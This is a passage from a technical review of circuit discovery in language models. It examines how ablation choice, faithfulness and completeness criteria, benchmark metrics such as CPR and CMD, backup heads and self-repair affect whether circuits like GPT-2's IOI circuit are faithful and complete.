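The constant is the same for every sentence, so it can't carry information about any particular one. Zero and a single overall mean are also constants, so the optimal constant can't raise the loss more than either does on the data used for fitting. The remaining loss is therefore a better estimate of how much the model's performance depends on the missing information. It measures something somewhat different from resampling, though, because the rest of the model receives a signal tuned to reduce the loss.

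*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, tested a simplified version that learns the constants separately from the circuit. This version found circuits about as good as those from mean ablation, but both did worse than swapping in activations from a matched sentence. The benchmark also grades every circuit in that last way, so the result mostly shows that a search does better when it uses the same ablation as the test, and is only weak evidence about which ablation is best.

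### Hand-derived circuits as answer keys

These problems also affect automatic methods when researchers treat hand-derived circuits as the correct answers to test them against. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), works backwards from the output. It resample-ablates one edge at a time and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. This takes a separate run for each edge.

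Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimated change in the loss L is

(z′ − z) · ∇L

where z is u's output on the original sentence, z′ is its output on the altered one, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every edge. The estimate treats the model as a straight line around the original input, and it can go badly wrong where the model is flat. In an invented example, a step outputs its input up to a maximum of 1. The input is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the altered one, so swapping it lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives this edge an effect of zero.

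*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) proposed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) to deal with this. It averages the gradient over several blends of the altered and original inputs. In the example, five evenly spaced blends give inputs of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at 0.6 and zero at the rest, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The true change is −1, so the estimate is still too small, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant.

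Earlier work had found that EAP recovers many of the components in hand-derived circuits. Hanna and colleagues tested whether its circuits also reproduced the behaviour of GPT-2 small on six tasks. On subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour until they had about 1,000 edges. Many of their heads had no inputs inside the circuit, so the next step removed them. The methods that did better gave a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP. The circuit fails on this task without that edge, even though omitting a single edge hardly changes the overlap with a hand-derived circuit.

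EAP-IG was at least as faithful as EAP on all six tasks. But both of these fast methods did relatively badly on IOI, the task with the best-known reference circuit, where they levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance. Circuits that Hanna and colleagues built by patching each edge separately quickly rose above 80% on IOI.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Overlap between two circuits correlated strongly with how well one worked in place of the other, with a correlation of 0.86 for node overlap. But this correlation came largely from pairs that shared almost everything or almost nothing, and it did not hold for pairs in between. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while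 the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

Miller and colleagues add that a hand-derived circuit may be the wrong standard for judging a circuit-finding algorithm. If researchers derived the circuit with one type of ablation and the algorithm searches with another, the algorithm can score lower for finding the right circuit for its own ablation. The hand-derived IOI circuit also contains no MLPs, so an algorithm that includes the essential first MLP would get no credit for it.

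### How a benchmark scores circuits now

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) grades circuits mainly by what they do. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt has a fixed partner that supplies the replacement activations, so every method faces the same ablation. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as

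f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the original prompt's answer and its partner's, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. Wang and colleagues' 87% lacks this baseline, so it gives the circuit credit for any preference that would remain with no circuit at all.

A method submits circuits at several sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges upwards. Mueller and colleagues then summarise f over all sizes k in two ways, because they found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals:

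CPR = ∫ f dk  (circuit performance ratio, higher is better)

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk  (circuit-model distance, 0 is best)

CPR suits a search for the parts that help the model do the task. Only CMD is relevant to how complete a diagram is, because a complete diagram has to explain everything the model does, including the parts that hurt performance. If a method's circuits have f = 2 up to half the network and f = 1 beyond that, its CPR is 1.5 and its CMD is 0.5. A method whose circuits match the network exactly at every size has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. CPR therefore ranks the overshooting method higher.

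EAP-IG, which approximates the result of patching each edge exactly, did best overall in the original comparison. Exact patching gave a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 on IOI in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. They also point out that it tests one edge at a time, so it can miss the joint effects of several edges.

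Three teams entered eight new methods in a shared task on the benchmark later that year. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept only edges whose estimated effect had a consistent sign across resamples of the data, and chose among them with a more careful search. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from several methods. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output, which is closest to what the optimistic argument recommends. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, give these results for IOI in GPT-2 small, on test data that the teams could not see:

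| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Consistent edges and careful search | 0.02 | 1.89 |
| Average of several methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Whole paths | 0.02 | 2.24 |

The two columns can't describe the same circuits. If f averages 2.43 over all sizes, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43, so those circuits could not have a CMD of 0.03. Each method must have produced one set of circuits for each measure, presumably by keeping only helpful edges for CPR and also keeping harmful ones for CMD. "The IOI circuit" that a paper reports for a method therefore depends on which measure the researchers were optimising for.

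The path method's success did not carry over. Its CMD for IOI in Qwen-2.5 was 0.57, where random circuits score 0.72.

A CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 is also weak evidence that a method finds a small, complete diagram, because CMD gives little weight to small circuits. Circuits with more than half of the network's edges make up half of the range of integration, while those with less than 2% make up about a fiftieth. A method whose circuits reproduced none of the behaviour at any tested size up to 2%, and all of it from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of about 0.03. It would still provide no usable diagram at the 1–2% size that Hanna and colleagues aim for. In GPT-2 small, 2% is some 650 edges, which is already a lot for a person to interpret.

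Newer methods have continued to improve scores on the benchmark. One of them, RelP, changes how gradients pass through the model's non-linear steps. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

The official leaderboard's main measure is CPR, which counts overshooting as success. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a method to rank components so that the top of the list makes a good circuit at any size. The method took first place with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Its circuits' preference for the right answer was therefore typically several times as strong as the model's. By the same arithmetic as before, their average CMD must be at least 4.6, whereas random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7.

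Arora and colleagues warn that the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide poor ones at others. They also report a measure that counts only how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) confirm that the winning method's IOI circuits in GPT-2 small overshoot considerably. A single untuned run of their method did better on CMD than the winning method's released circuits. They also give more weight to small circuits and add a test of what the model loses when the circuit is ablated, which faithfulness doesn't measure.

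### Whether a better score picks the better circuit

A faithfulness score that depends on the test could still help in choosing between two circuits if it usually ranks the better one higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's. For most tasks, they then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on new prompts, always with resample ablation. By that measure, the published IOI circuit agrees with GPT-2 small 99% of the time. It can do so whether it reproduces 87% or 150% of the logit difference, because the answer stays the same as long as the right name has the higher logit.

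They then altered the published IOI circuit by swapping some of its connections for others, and compared each altered version with the original. When the faithfulness score also used resample ablation, the circuit with the worse answers was rated more faithful in 4.4% of comparisons. With mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues used, this rose to 33.9%, and the circuit rated more faithful agreed with the model 6.6 percentage points less often on average. Part of that increase may reflect the mismatch between the two ablations, since Geng and colleagues always judged the answers under resampling. This fits Miller and colleagues' view that circuits tested with different ablations are doing different tasks.

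The results for automatic methods don't have that weakness, because both measurements used resample ablation. Among circuits from four methods, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a small change in probabilities can flip a close answer while a large change may leave the answer the same. But Geng and colleagues also found a more specific cause. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and some circuits work better than others on those unusual inputs. In 100 cases selected because the score kept ranking the worse circuit higher, restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed the ranking in 96. Because of that selection, the result doesn't measure how common the problem is. It does show that a circuit can score well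 because its parts still work under ablation, whether or not the intact model computes the answer that way.

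## Completeness, or whether the circuit leaves out anything the model uses

The third premise of the optimistic argument is that testing one part at a time finds everything the model uses. This fails when either of two routes is enough to produce the same answer, because ablating only one of them changes nothing. Suppose routes C₁ and C₂ act as a logical OR, so that the model gives a logit difference of 3 when either or both are running.

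A diagram that contains only C₁ is perfectly faithful, and the omission shows only when the researcher removes C₁ from both the circuit and the model:

| Removed from both | Circuit (C₁ only) | Full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues use an example like this, without the numbers, to motivate their definition of completeness.

### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

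Let C be the circuit, M the full model and K any set of nodes in the circuit. As before, F is the average logit difference. The incompleteness score for K is

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

where the backslash means "with these nodes ablated". A circuit is complete if this score is small for every subset K of C.

C \ K runs only the circuit's nodes that are not in K, and M \ K differs only in that it also runs the nodes outside the circuit. The score therefore measures how much the nodes outside the circuit contribute once K is removed. If they contribute nothing to the task under any circumstances, the score is zero for every K.

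Removing the circuit's nodes one at a time isn't enough to show that the circuit is complete. If a model has three interchangeable routes and the diagram lists two, the circuit and the model still perform equally well when either listed route is removed. The missing route is revealed only when both are removed, because the model still works and the circuit doesn't. Any combination of listed parts could hide a missing one, so the definition covers all subsets.

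A circuit with 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million. Scoring every subset for both the circuit and the model, averaged over only 200 sentences, would take about 27 billion runs, and each additional head would double that number. Researchers can therefore only search for subsets with a high score. Finding one is enough to show that the circuit is incomplete, but a search that finds none doesn't prove that it is complete.

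### The backup heads

Most classes in the IOI circuit contain several similar heads. To check whether they had missed any, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. These heads have the largest positive direct effects on the logits, but ablating them reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated their first sweep with the name movers still ablated. Some heads that had only slightly affected the logits before were now the main contributors. They kept the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and were not already in another class, and called them backup name movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary and report that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behavior.

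The name "backup name mover" is more accurate about when these heads matter than about what they do. Four of them attend and copy much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to "John" and mostly copies it. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John".

Some of the compensation came from the negative name movers, which the diagram already includes. After the ablation, they pushed less strongly against the right answer, and 10.7 even began to push towards it. If 10.7 normally suppresses a name that earlier heads have already copied, as the later work on copy suppression suggests, it has less to suppress once those heads are ablated. The model then recovers part of its logit difference because the suppression is weaker.

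Path patching found the name movers because it froze all the other heads, so none of them could compensate. Ordinary ablation of the whole class would have made the name movers look as if they hardly matter. But path patching from a normal run can't reveal the backups, because freezing the other heads also keeps the backups dormant. Compensation may also have affected the later sweeps. When Wang and colleagues patched paths into the name movers' queries, the heads after the name movers recomputed as usual, so the backups could have hidden part of the effect.

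### What the search over subsets found

Wang and colleagues looked for signs that the circuit was incomplete by removing ten random subsets of it, then each class of heads, and then subsets chosen by a greedy search. They report small scores for every random subset and every class, which suggested that the circuit was complete.

The random subsets were a weak test. A random subset contains 13 of the 26 heads on average, and removing that many probably damages the circuit and the model so badly that their scores are similar. A backup head missing from the circuit is also easiest to detect when all the heads it backs up have been removed, and only about one random subset in eight contains all three name movers.

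Removing whole classes is a better test, because heads of the same class are the most likely to compensate for one another. But Wang and colleagues give no threshold for a "small" score, and another of their tables makes the result for the name movers less reassuring. In that table, the circuit without the name movers has a logit difference of 2.11. If the full model without them is 5% below 3.56, its logit difference is about 3.4, roughly 1.3 higher than the circuit's. The 2.11 and 3.4 may come from different samples, since the same table lists the intact circuit at 2.62 instead of the 3.10 that the faithfulness result implies.

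The greedy search started with nothing removed. At each step it drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and removed the one that seemed most damaging. Wang and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the five highest-scoring sets. With the worst set removed, the circuit and the model differed by 3.09 (the incompleteness score), which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. The faithfulness result is also 87%, but this is a coincidence. That figure is the share of the logit difference that the circuit reproduces with nothing removed.

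The highest incompleteness score over all subsets could be higher still. Wang and colleagues say their search maximised this score, but each step of their printed algorithm removes the head that most changes the circuit's logit difference, without checking the effect on the model. Removing a head can change the logit difference of the circuit and the model by the same large amount, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. A search that compared the two at each step might have found subsets with higher scores.

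Wang and colleagues could not interpret the sets, which mix heads from several classes. They list four of them, each with four to seven heads. The smallest consists of one negative name mover, one induction head and both previous-token heads. Name mover 9.9 appears in the other three.

All four sets contain at least one induction head and at least one previous-token head, which help to signal where the repeated name first occurred. If the full model performed better than the circuit with these heads removed, it may have another way to produce that signal, which the diagram omits. The score is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which performed better, and nobody seems to have investigated this possibility in these experiments.

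The naive circuit, which has 13 heads and no backups, was slightly more faithful than the full circuit. But when random subsets or whole classes of heads were removed from both the model and the naive circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. Under the greedy search, the naive and full circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. Adding the other 13 heads therefore fixed the failures that were easy to find but made little difference to the worst ones.

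### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favors networks that still work without them. They left open whether backups also appear in tasks other than IOI.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is resample-ablated and everything after it is recomputed.

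For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes that direct effect and may also break later layers that depend on it. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in late layers. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues looked at closely, one later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 partly made up for it. They named this the Hydra effect. The compensation is partial, and ablation still lowers the logit on average.

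They also found that some later MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less when an earlier attention layer no longer raised it. Wang and colleagues had seen the same kind of weakening in the negative name movers.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as

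self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, a head might add 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. Replacing its output with one resampled from unrelated text, which adds about 0, changes the direct effect by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the loss.

On a million tokens of text, many heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, as did many later-layer heads in other models. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Some tokens showed almost none, while for others the model overcompensated and the logit rose after the ablation. A fixed correction, such as assuming that self-repair always masks 70% of a late head's effect, would therefore be wrong.

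Possibly 30% of the repair comes from layer normalisation alone. Removing a head's output usually makes the final residual stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which makes all the remaining contributions larger. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no later head or MLP responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

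Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, rather than −0.5. The 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the loss without any other component taking over the head's role.

The type of ablation matters here too. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. In another head of the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

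Repair by rescaling probably matters less for IOI. Rescaling changes a logit difference in proportion to its size, so a ratio of 1.02 would add only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56. That can't explain why removing the name movers had so little effect. But it does show that self-repair isn't always a sign of a missing node, because a model where rescaling did most of the repair would have no backup node to add to the diagram.

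It is still unclear why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda tentatively favour the idea that each layer refines a running prediction of the next token. Later layers would then correct errors in that prediction, including those caused by an ablation. On that view, self-repair would be a side effect of how the model normally works, and researchers should expect to find it in most circuits.

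### Objections to the criterion

Niels and Iván, who took part in the MATS research programme in winter 2023–24, argue in a LessWrong post that the formal definition of completeness doesn't match the ordinary meaning of the word. When K is empty, the incompleteness score is |F(C) − F(M)|, which is the faithfulness gap, so a circuit that isn't faithful can't be complete. A high score could mean that the circuit lacks a backup or that it performs the task badly with nothing removed, so a researcher has to report which K produced it.

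They also object that the criterion only involves removing parts, while an incomplete circuit needs more parts. This objection seems too strong. The nodes missing from the diagram still run in M \ K, so they affect the score whenever they matter. In the example with two routes, the gap of 3 shows that something is missing, but not what it is or where in the network to look for it.

Their most striking example is a circuit that becomes complete when a part is deleted. In this model, node A does the whole task by itself. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. If only one of them is present, the sum is wrong and the model fails. Under zero ablation, the possible circuits score as follows:

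| Circuit | F | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 (the full model) | 1 | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No |
| A | 1 | Yes |

The circuit with A and +1 is incomplete but, counterintuitively, removing +1 makes it complete.

The example depends partly on the type of ablation. Mean ablation would replace the −1 node's output with its average, which is also −1, so the two constants would still cancel and the circuit with A and +1 would pass. Niels and Iván add that the problem also arises when the pair isn't perfectly constant. Real models contain parts that counteract others, such as the negative name movers, so a circuit that includes only one side of such a pair can fail for this reason.

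The verdict on the circuit with A and +1 is less clearly wrong. That circuit leaves out −1, which the model needs to cancel +1, and either adding −1 or deleting +1 would repair it. The criterion correctly detects that the circuit doesn't match the model. Oddly, though, two different diagrams pass, one with the cancelling pair and one without it. Ablation can't settle whether the model "uses" a pair of nodes that has no net effect, because the answer depends on what "uses" means.

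### Removing the whole circuit

A simpler test is to remove the circuit from the model. If the model can still do the task, the circuit must have left something out. In the example with two routes, removing C₁ leaves the model at 3, so the diagram fails the test.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, prefer this test because a few sampled subsets can't give a reliable picture of all the others. It takes only one comparison. In terms of the earlier criterion, it is the case where K is the entire circuit:

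|F(∅) − F(M \ C)|

F(∅) is the score with every component removed, which should be near zero. The removal test therefore checks one of the 67 million subsets for IOI. It can reveal a second route that works independently of the circuit, but not one that shares a step with the circuit, because removing the circuit also removes that step.

The shared step is a serious weakness because a very small part of the network can pass the test. Ablating the first MLP in GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI, so a "circuit" consisting only of that MLP would pass, although it leaves out every head that moves a name. Passing the removal test shows that a circuit is necessary for the task, but a necessary circuit can still be incomplete.

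Yu and colleagues built a search method, DiscoGP, around this test. It learns which weights and edges to keep by minimising the sum of three penalties: one for failing to reproduce the model's answers, one for leaving a remainder that can still tell the answers apart, and one for size. They compared it with three other methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. With the circuit removed, the model chose between the two names with 49% to 58% accuracy for every method, where guessing would give 50%, so the test hardly distinguishes the methods on this task.

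The circuit from ACDC shows why that is a problem, because it passes the removal test almost perfectly although it can't do the task. On its own, the circuit chose the right name only 51.6% of the time, and the rest of the model without it was right 50.6% of the time. The test separated the methods better on grammatical agreement (for example, continuing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves" instead of "herself"). Accuracy after removal was 55% for ACDC and 21% for the version of DiscoGP that selects only edges.

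All of these figures come from zero ablation. Yu and colleagues argue that other methods are too lenient because the replacement activations still resemble the originals. For IOI, they measured the cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. They found 0.94 for mean ablation and 0.996 for values from a matched sentence, compared with 0.60 for values from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that a lot of information about the task may survive.

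The similarity figures are weak evidence for this. Most of an activation in an IOI sentence encodes what the original and matched sentences share, such as grammar and word positions. The part that identifies the right name could be a small fraction of the vector, and replacing it is enough to destroy the answer. Zero ablation also removes the shared part, so the model may fail for reasons that have little to do with choosing between the names.

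Even so, the hand-derived circuit may be missing components that DiscoGP's circuits include. DiscoGP's circuits kept every MLP and relied more on heads in the early layers, while leaving out many of the middle and upper heads that ACDC selects. Yu and colleagues treat the ACDC circuit as equivalent to the hand-derived one and conclude that both overlook essential components. Wang and colleagues' own findings support this conclusion for the MLPs. It is hard to tell how much of the early heads' work is specific to IOI and how much is general processing that any task would need.

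### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The results so far suggest that whether a test finds a part depends on how that part combines with others. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these combinations into three types. In an AND gate, the receiver needs all of its senders. In an OR gate, it needs only one of them. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately and the contributions add up.

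They also work out which gates are missed by noising and by denoising, the two directions of testing that Heimersheim and Nanda described. Noising puts altered activations into a normal run, and denoising puts normal activations into an altered run.

Their toy model has two senders and one receiver. Each sender normally writes 1, and writes 0 when ablated, except that one sender in the ADDER gate normally writes 1.5. If x is the sum of what the senders write, the receiver computes max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and x for ADDER.

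| Gate | Normal run | One sender noised | Both ablated | One sender restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 or 1 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising either sender of the AND gate changes the output from 1 to 0, so noising finds both. It finds neither sender of the OR gate, because the other sender keeps the output at 1. When denoising, restoring one sender leaves the AND gate's output at 0 but returns the OR gate's output to 1, so denoising finds both senders of the OR gate and neither sender of the AND gate. Noising and denoising each find both senders of the ADDER gate.

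The search method also matters. With noising on an OR gate, ACDC permanently removes the first sender it tests, which makes the other essential, so which one it keeps depends on the search order. EAP estimates each edge's effect with all the others in place, so it finds neither.

Chen and colleagues then derive the smallest circuit that passes each test. A faithful circuit needs every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. To pass the removal test, a circuit needs every edge of the OR and ADDER gates but only one edge of each AND gate, because losing one sender disables an AND gate. A circuit can therefore pass the removal test while omitting parts the model needs. The toy results imply that a diagram has to pass both tests to include all three kinds of gate in full.

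To fix this, they run each search in both directions and combine the results. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. This takes only a constant multiple of the original computation, whereas testing every combination of edges would quickly become impossible.

The sorting depends on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will appear only in the longer list and be mistaken for AND edges. Chen and colleagues found the fewest such errors when the two lists were about the same length, so they kept the lengths equal. They did this for practical reasons, and a model may not contain equal numbers of AND and OR edges.

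They tested the method on GPT-2 small with IOI, the greater-than task and grammatical agreement, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuits reduced the model's performance more than removing same-sized circuits found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, which misses OR gates entirely under noising.

The combined circuits also varied less across random seeds. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 seeds and counted how many edges differed between pairs of circuits. For IOI circuits with 5,000 edges, noising alone produced an average of 127 more differences than the combined method when the search used ACDC, and about 510 more when it used EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep. This is expected if noising keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate. The gap was only about 15 with EAP, which picks no OR edges.

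In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads of the same class. For instance, an S-inhibition head could take its signal from any of several induction heads. AND gates usually combined heads of different classes, such as the S-inhibition and induction heads that feed a name mover. These patterns make sense, since heads should be interchangeable when they do the same job but not otherwise.

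ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output than AND or OR gates. Tests of one part at a time do find ADDER edges, so the third premise may hold for much of the effect on these tasks even though it fails as a general rule. The estimate depends on the sorting being right, and Chen and colleagues measured it on circuits that a search had already found, so it doesn't cover whatever the search missed.

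Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than the usual ones, and they see their contribution as mainly theoretical. Finding the second edge of an OR gate can't raise faithfulness, because one edge is enough to activate the gate.

Dormant backups don't fit the scheme well. In an OR gate, both senders are active in a normal run, so restoring one of them in an altered run brings the output back. A backup name mover writes little towards the answer while the name movers are working, so restoring its normal output should have little effect. Denoising would miss it for nearly the same reason that noising does. A head that becomes active only when another is absent involves a NOT, which none of the three gates includes. To find such a head, a researcher still has to remove the heads it backs up and look again.

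### A search for backup circuits

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did that kind of search for a different behaviour. A model should expect a person after "The bridge was inspected by the" and a thing or an event after "The bridge was flooded by the". They used EAP-IG to find circuits for this distinction in GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the smallest tested circuit that reached 85% faithfulness.

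They then removed the circuit and ran the search again on what was left. If the model had a backup circuit, the second search should have found it. In all four models, the best circuit in the remaining graph had a faithfulness of 0.0004 or less. When they repeated the test after removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the highest faithfulness was 0.056.

The top 20 edges were unusually important. Ablating them in the full model reduced faithfulness to 0.056 or less, while ablating any other set of 20 high-ranking edges that Punzo and colleagues tried left faithfulness at 0.58 or higher. When the top 20 were ablated, the rest of the network was still running and could have compensated, as it did when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, but it evidently did not.

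The result is solid evidence against a compact, independent backup for the whole circuit, but weaker evidence against backups for individual steps. The connection from the input to the first MLP ranked among the most important, and removing it may also remove the input that a backup for a later step depends on. The same could happen in IOI, where removing the heads that locate the repeated name would also remove the signal that the backup name movers depend on. Wang and colleagues found those backups by removing one late step and leaving the earlier ones intact.

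Punzo and colleagues also caution that their search doesn't rule out redundancy spread over many edges, or a backup that a different measure or dataset would reveal. An automatic method found their circuits, which were large, containing 7–13% of the edges in three of the four models. A hand-derived diagram of the same behaviour would probably contain far fewer edges, so it could omit more backups.

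### Whether dormant backups belong in the diagram

The completeness criterion requires a circuit to include all the backup heads. Niels and Iván think one can argue for or against this requirement. In their example, a task needs node A and either B₁ or B₂, and B₁ normally keeps B₂ inactive. The circuit with A and B₁ describes a normal run, but it fails the criterion because removing B₁ breaks the circuit but not the full model, where B₂ takes over.

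If the diagram is supposed to explain how the model produces "Mary" on an ordinary IOI sentence, there is a case for leaving B₂ out, because the head contributes nothing on that sentence. It becomes active only after a researcher has put the network into a state that no input would produce. Including backups also leaves no obvious place to stop. Someone could remove the backups too and look for heads that compensate for them, and the list might grow until it contained most of the model. The 2% threshold for the backup name movers set a stopping point, but a different threshold would have given a different diagram.

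The argument for including B₂ is that anyone who uses a circuit to predict the results of an intervention needs to know about the parts that respond to it. Someone who wanted to prevent GPT-2 small from completing these sentences correctly might delete the three name movers, because the diagram of a normal run shows them writing the answer, but the logit difference would fall by only 5%.

It may also be wrong to call the backups dormant. Before the ablation, they slightly increased the IOI logit difference on average. Rushing and Nanda found that direct effects and repair vary greatly between tokens, so a head with a small average effect could have a large effect on some sentences. Most of the backup name movers also affected predictions on repeated random tokens, so a head that is a backup for one task can do ordinary work on another.

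The two sides are mostly answering different questions, and one diagram can serve both if it shows the heads that contribute in a normal run separately from the backups, and notes which heads must be missing before each backup matters. Wang and colleagues came close to this by giving the backup name movers their own class. A diagram meant only to describe normal runs could reasonably omit the backups, but researchers should not then present it as predicting the effect of deleting heads.

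The IOI circuit includes the backup name movers and still had an incompleteness score of 3.09 under the greedy search. The parts responsible for that gap could be further backups that are inactive on ordinary sentences, in which case the diagram might still describe the normal run well. They could equally be parts that contribute on every sentence. The score can't distinguish these possibilities, because it only compares the model with the circuit after removing something from both. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure what the parts missing from the diagram contribute while everything in the diagram is still working.

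## How much the unlisted paths contribute

A researcher can test whether the paths missing from a diagram contribute on ordinary sentences by running the listed paths normally and sending a different input along all the others. If a few paths carry nearly all of the effect, as the fourth premise of the optimistic argument requires, the output should barely change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues expressed the result of this test as a percentage.

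### One copy of the input for every path

Their method uses the finest drawing of the network, in which each path has its own copy of the input. For the two-layer network from earlier, this is

output = x₀ + f₀(x₁) + f₁(x₂ + f₀(x₃))

Suppose that f₀(x) = 0.5x and f₁(z) = 0.2z, that the real input is 1 and that the other input is 0. On the real input the output is 1.8, which the four paths make up as follows:

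| Path | Copy of the input | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the output | x₀ | 1 | 55.6% |
| Through f₀ | x₁ | 0.5 | 27.8% |
| Through f₁ | x₂ | 0.2 | 11.1% |
| Through f₀, then f₁ | x₃ | 0.1 | 5.6% |

A researcher who lists only the first two paths sets x₀ and x₁ to 1 and the other copies to 0. The output falls to 1.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score the list with

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

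The unexplained effect is how far the output moves when the unlisted paths receive the other input, and the total effect is how far it moves when all paths do. Here the two effects are 0.3 and 1.8, so the list explains 83% of the total effect. In a real test, both are averages over many pairs of inputs. An empty list scores 0%. A list can score below 0%, for example if it contains only one of two paths that normally cancel.

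All the unlisted paths receive the same other input. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later step averages their results. If all three receive one other input, the average is a value the model could produce on an ordinary prompt, but if each receives a different input, the average might be a value that never otherwise occurs. Using one input also lets a researcher leave out two paths that cancel, such as one carrying x and another carrying −x, although each would look important if tested alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that such a cancellation may hold only on the tested inputs.

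### Shares that don't add up

The shares in the table add up because both layers are linear. If f₁ is non-linear, a path's contribution depends on the other paths. The paths from x₂ and x₃ add 1 and 0.5 to the input of f₁. If f₁ outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, the two paths form an AND gate. If f₁ outputs its input capped at 0.5, they form an OR gate.

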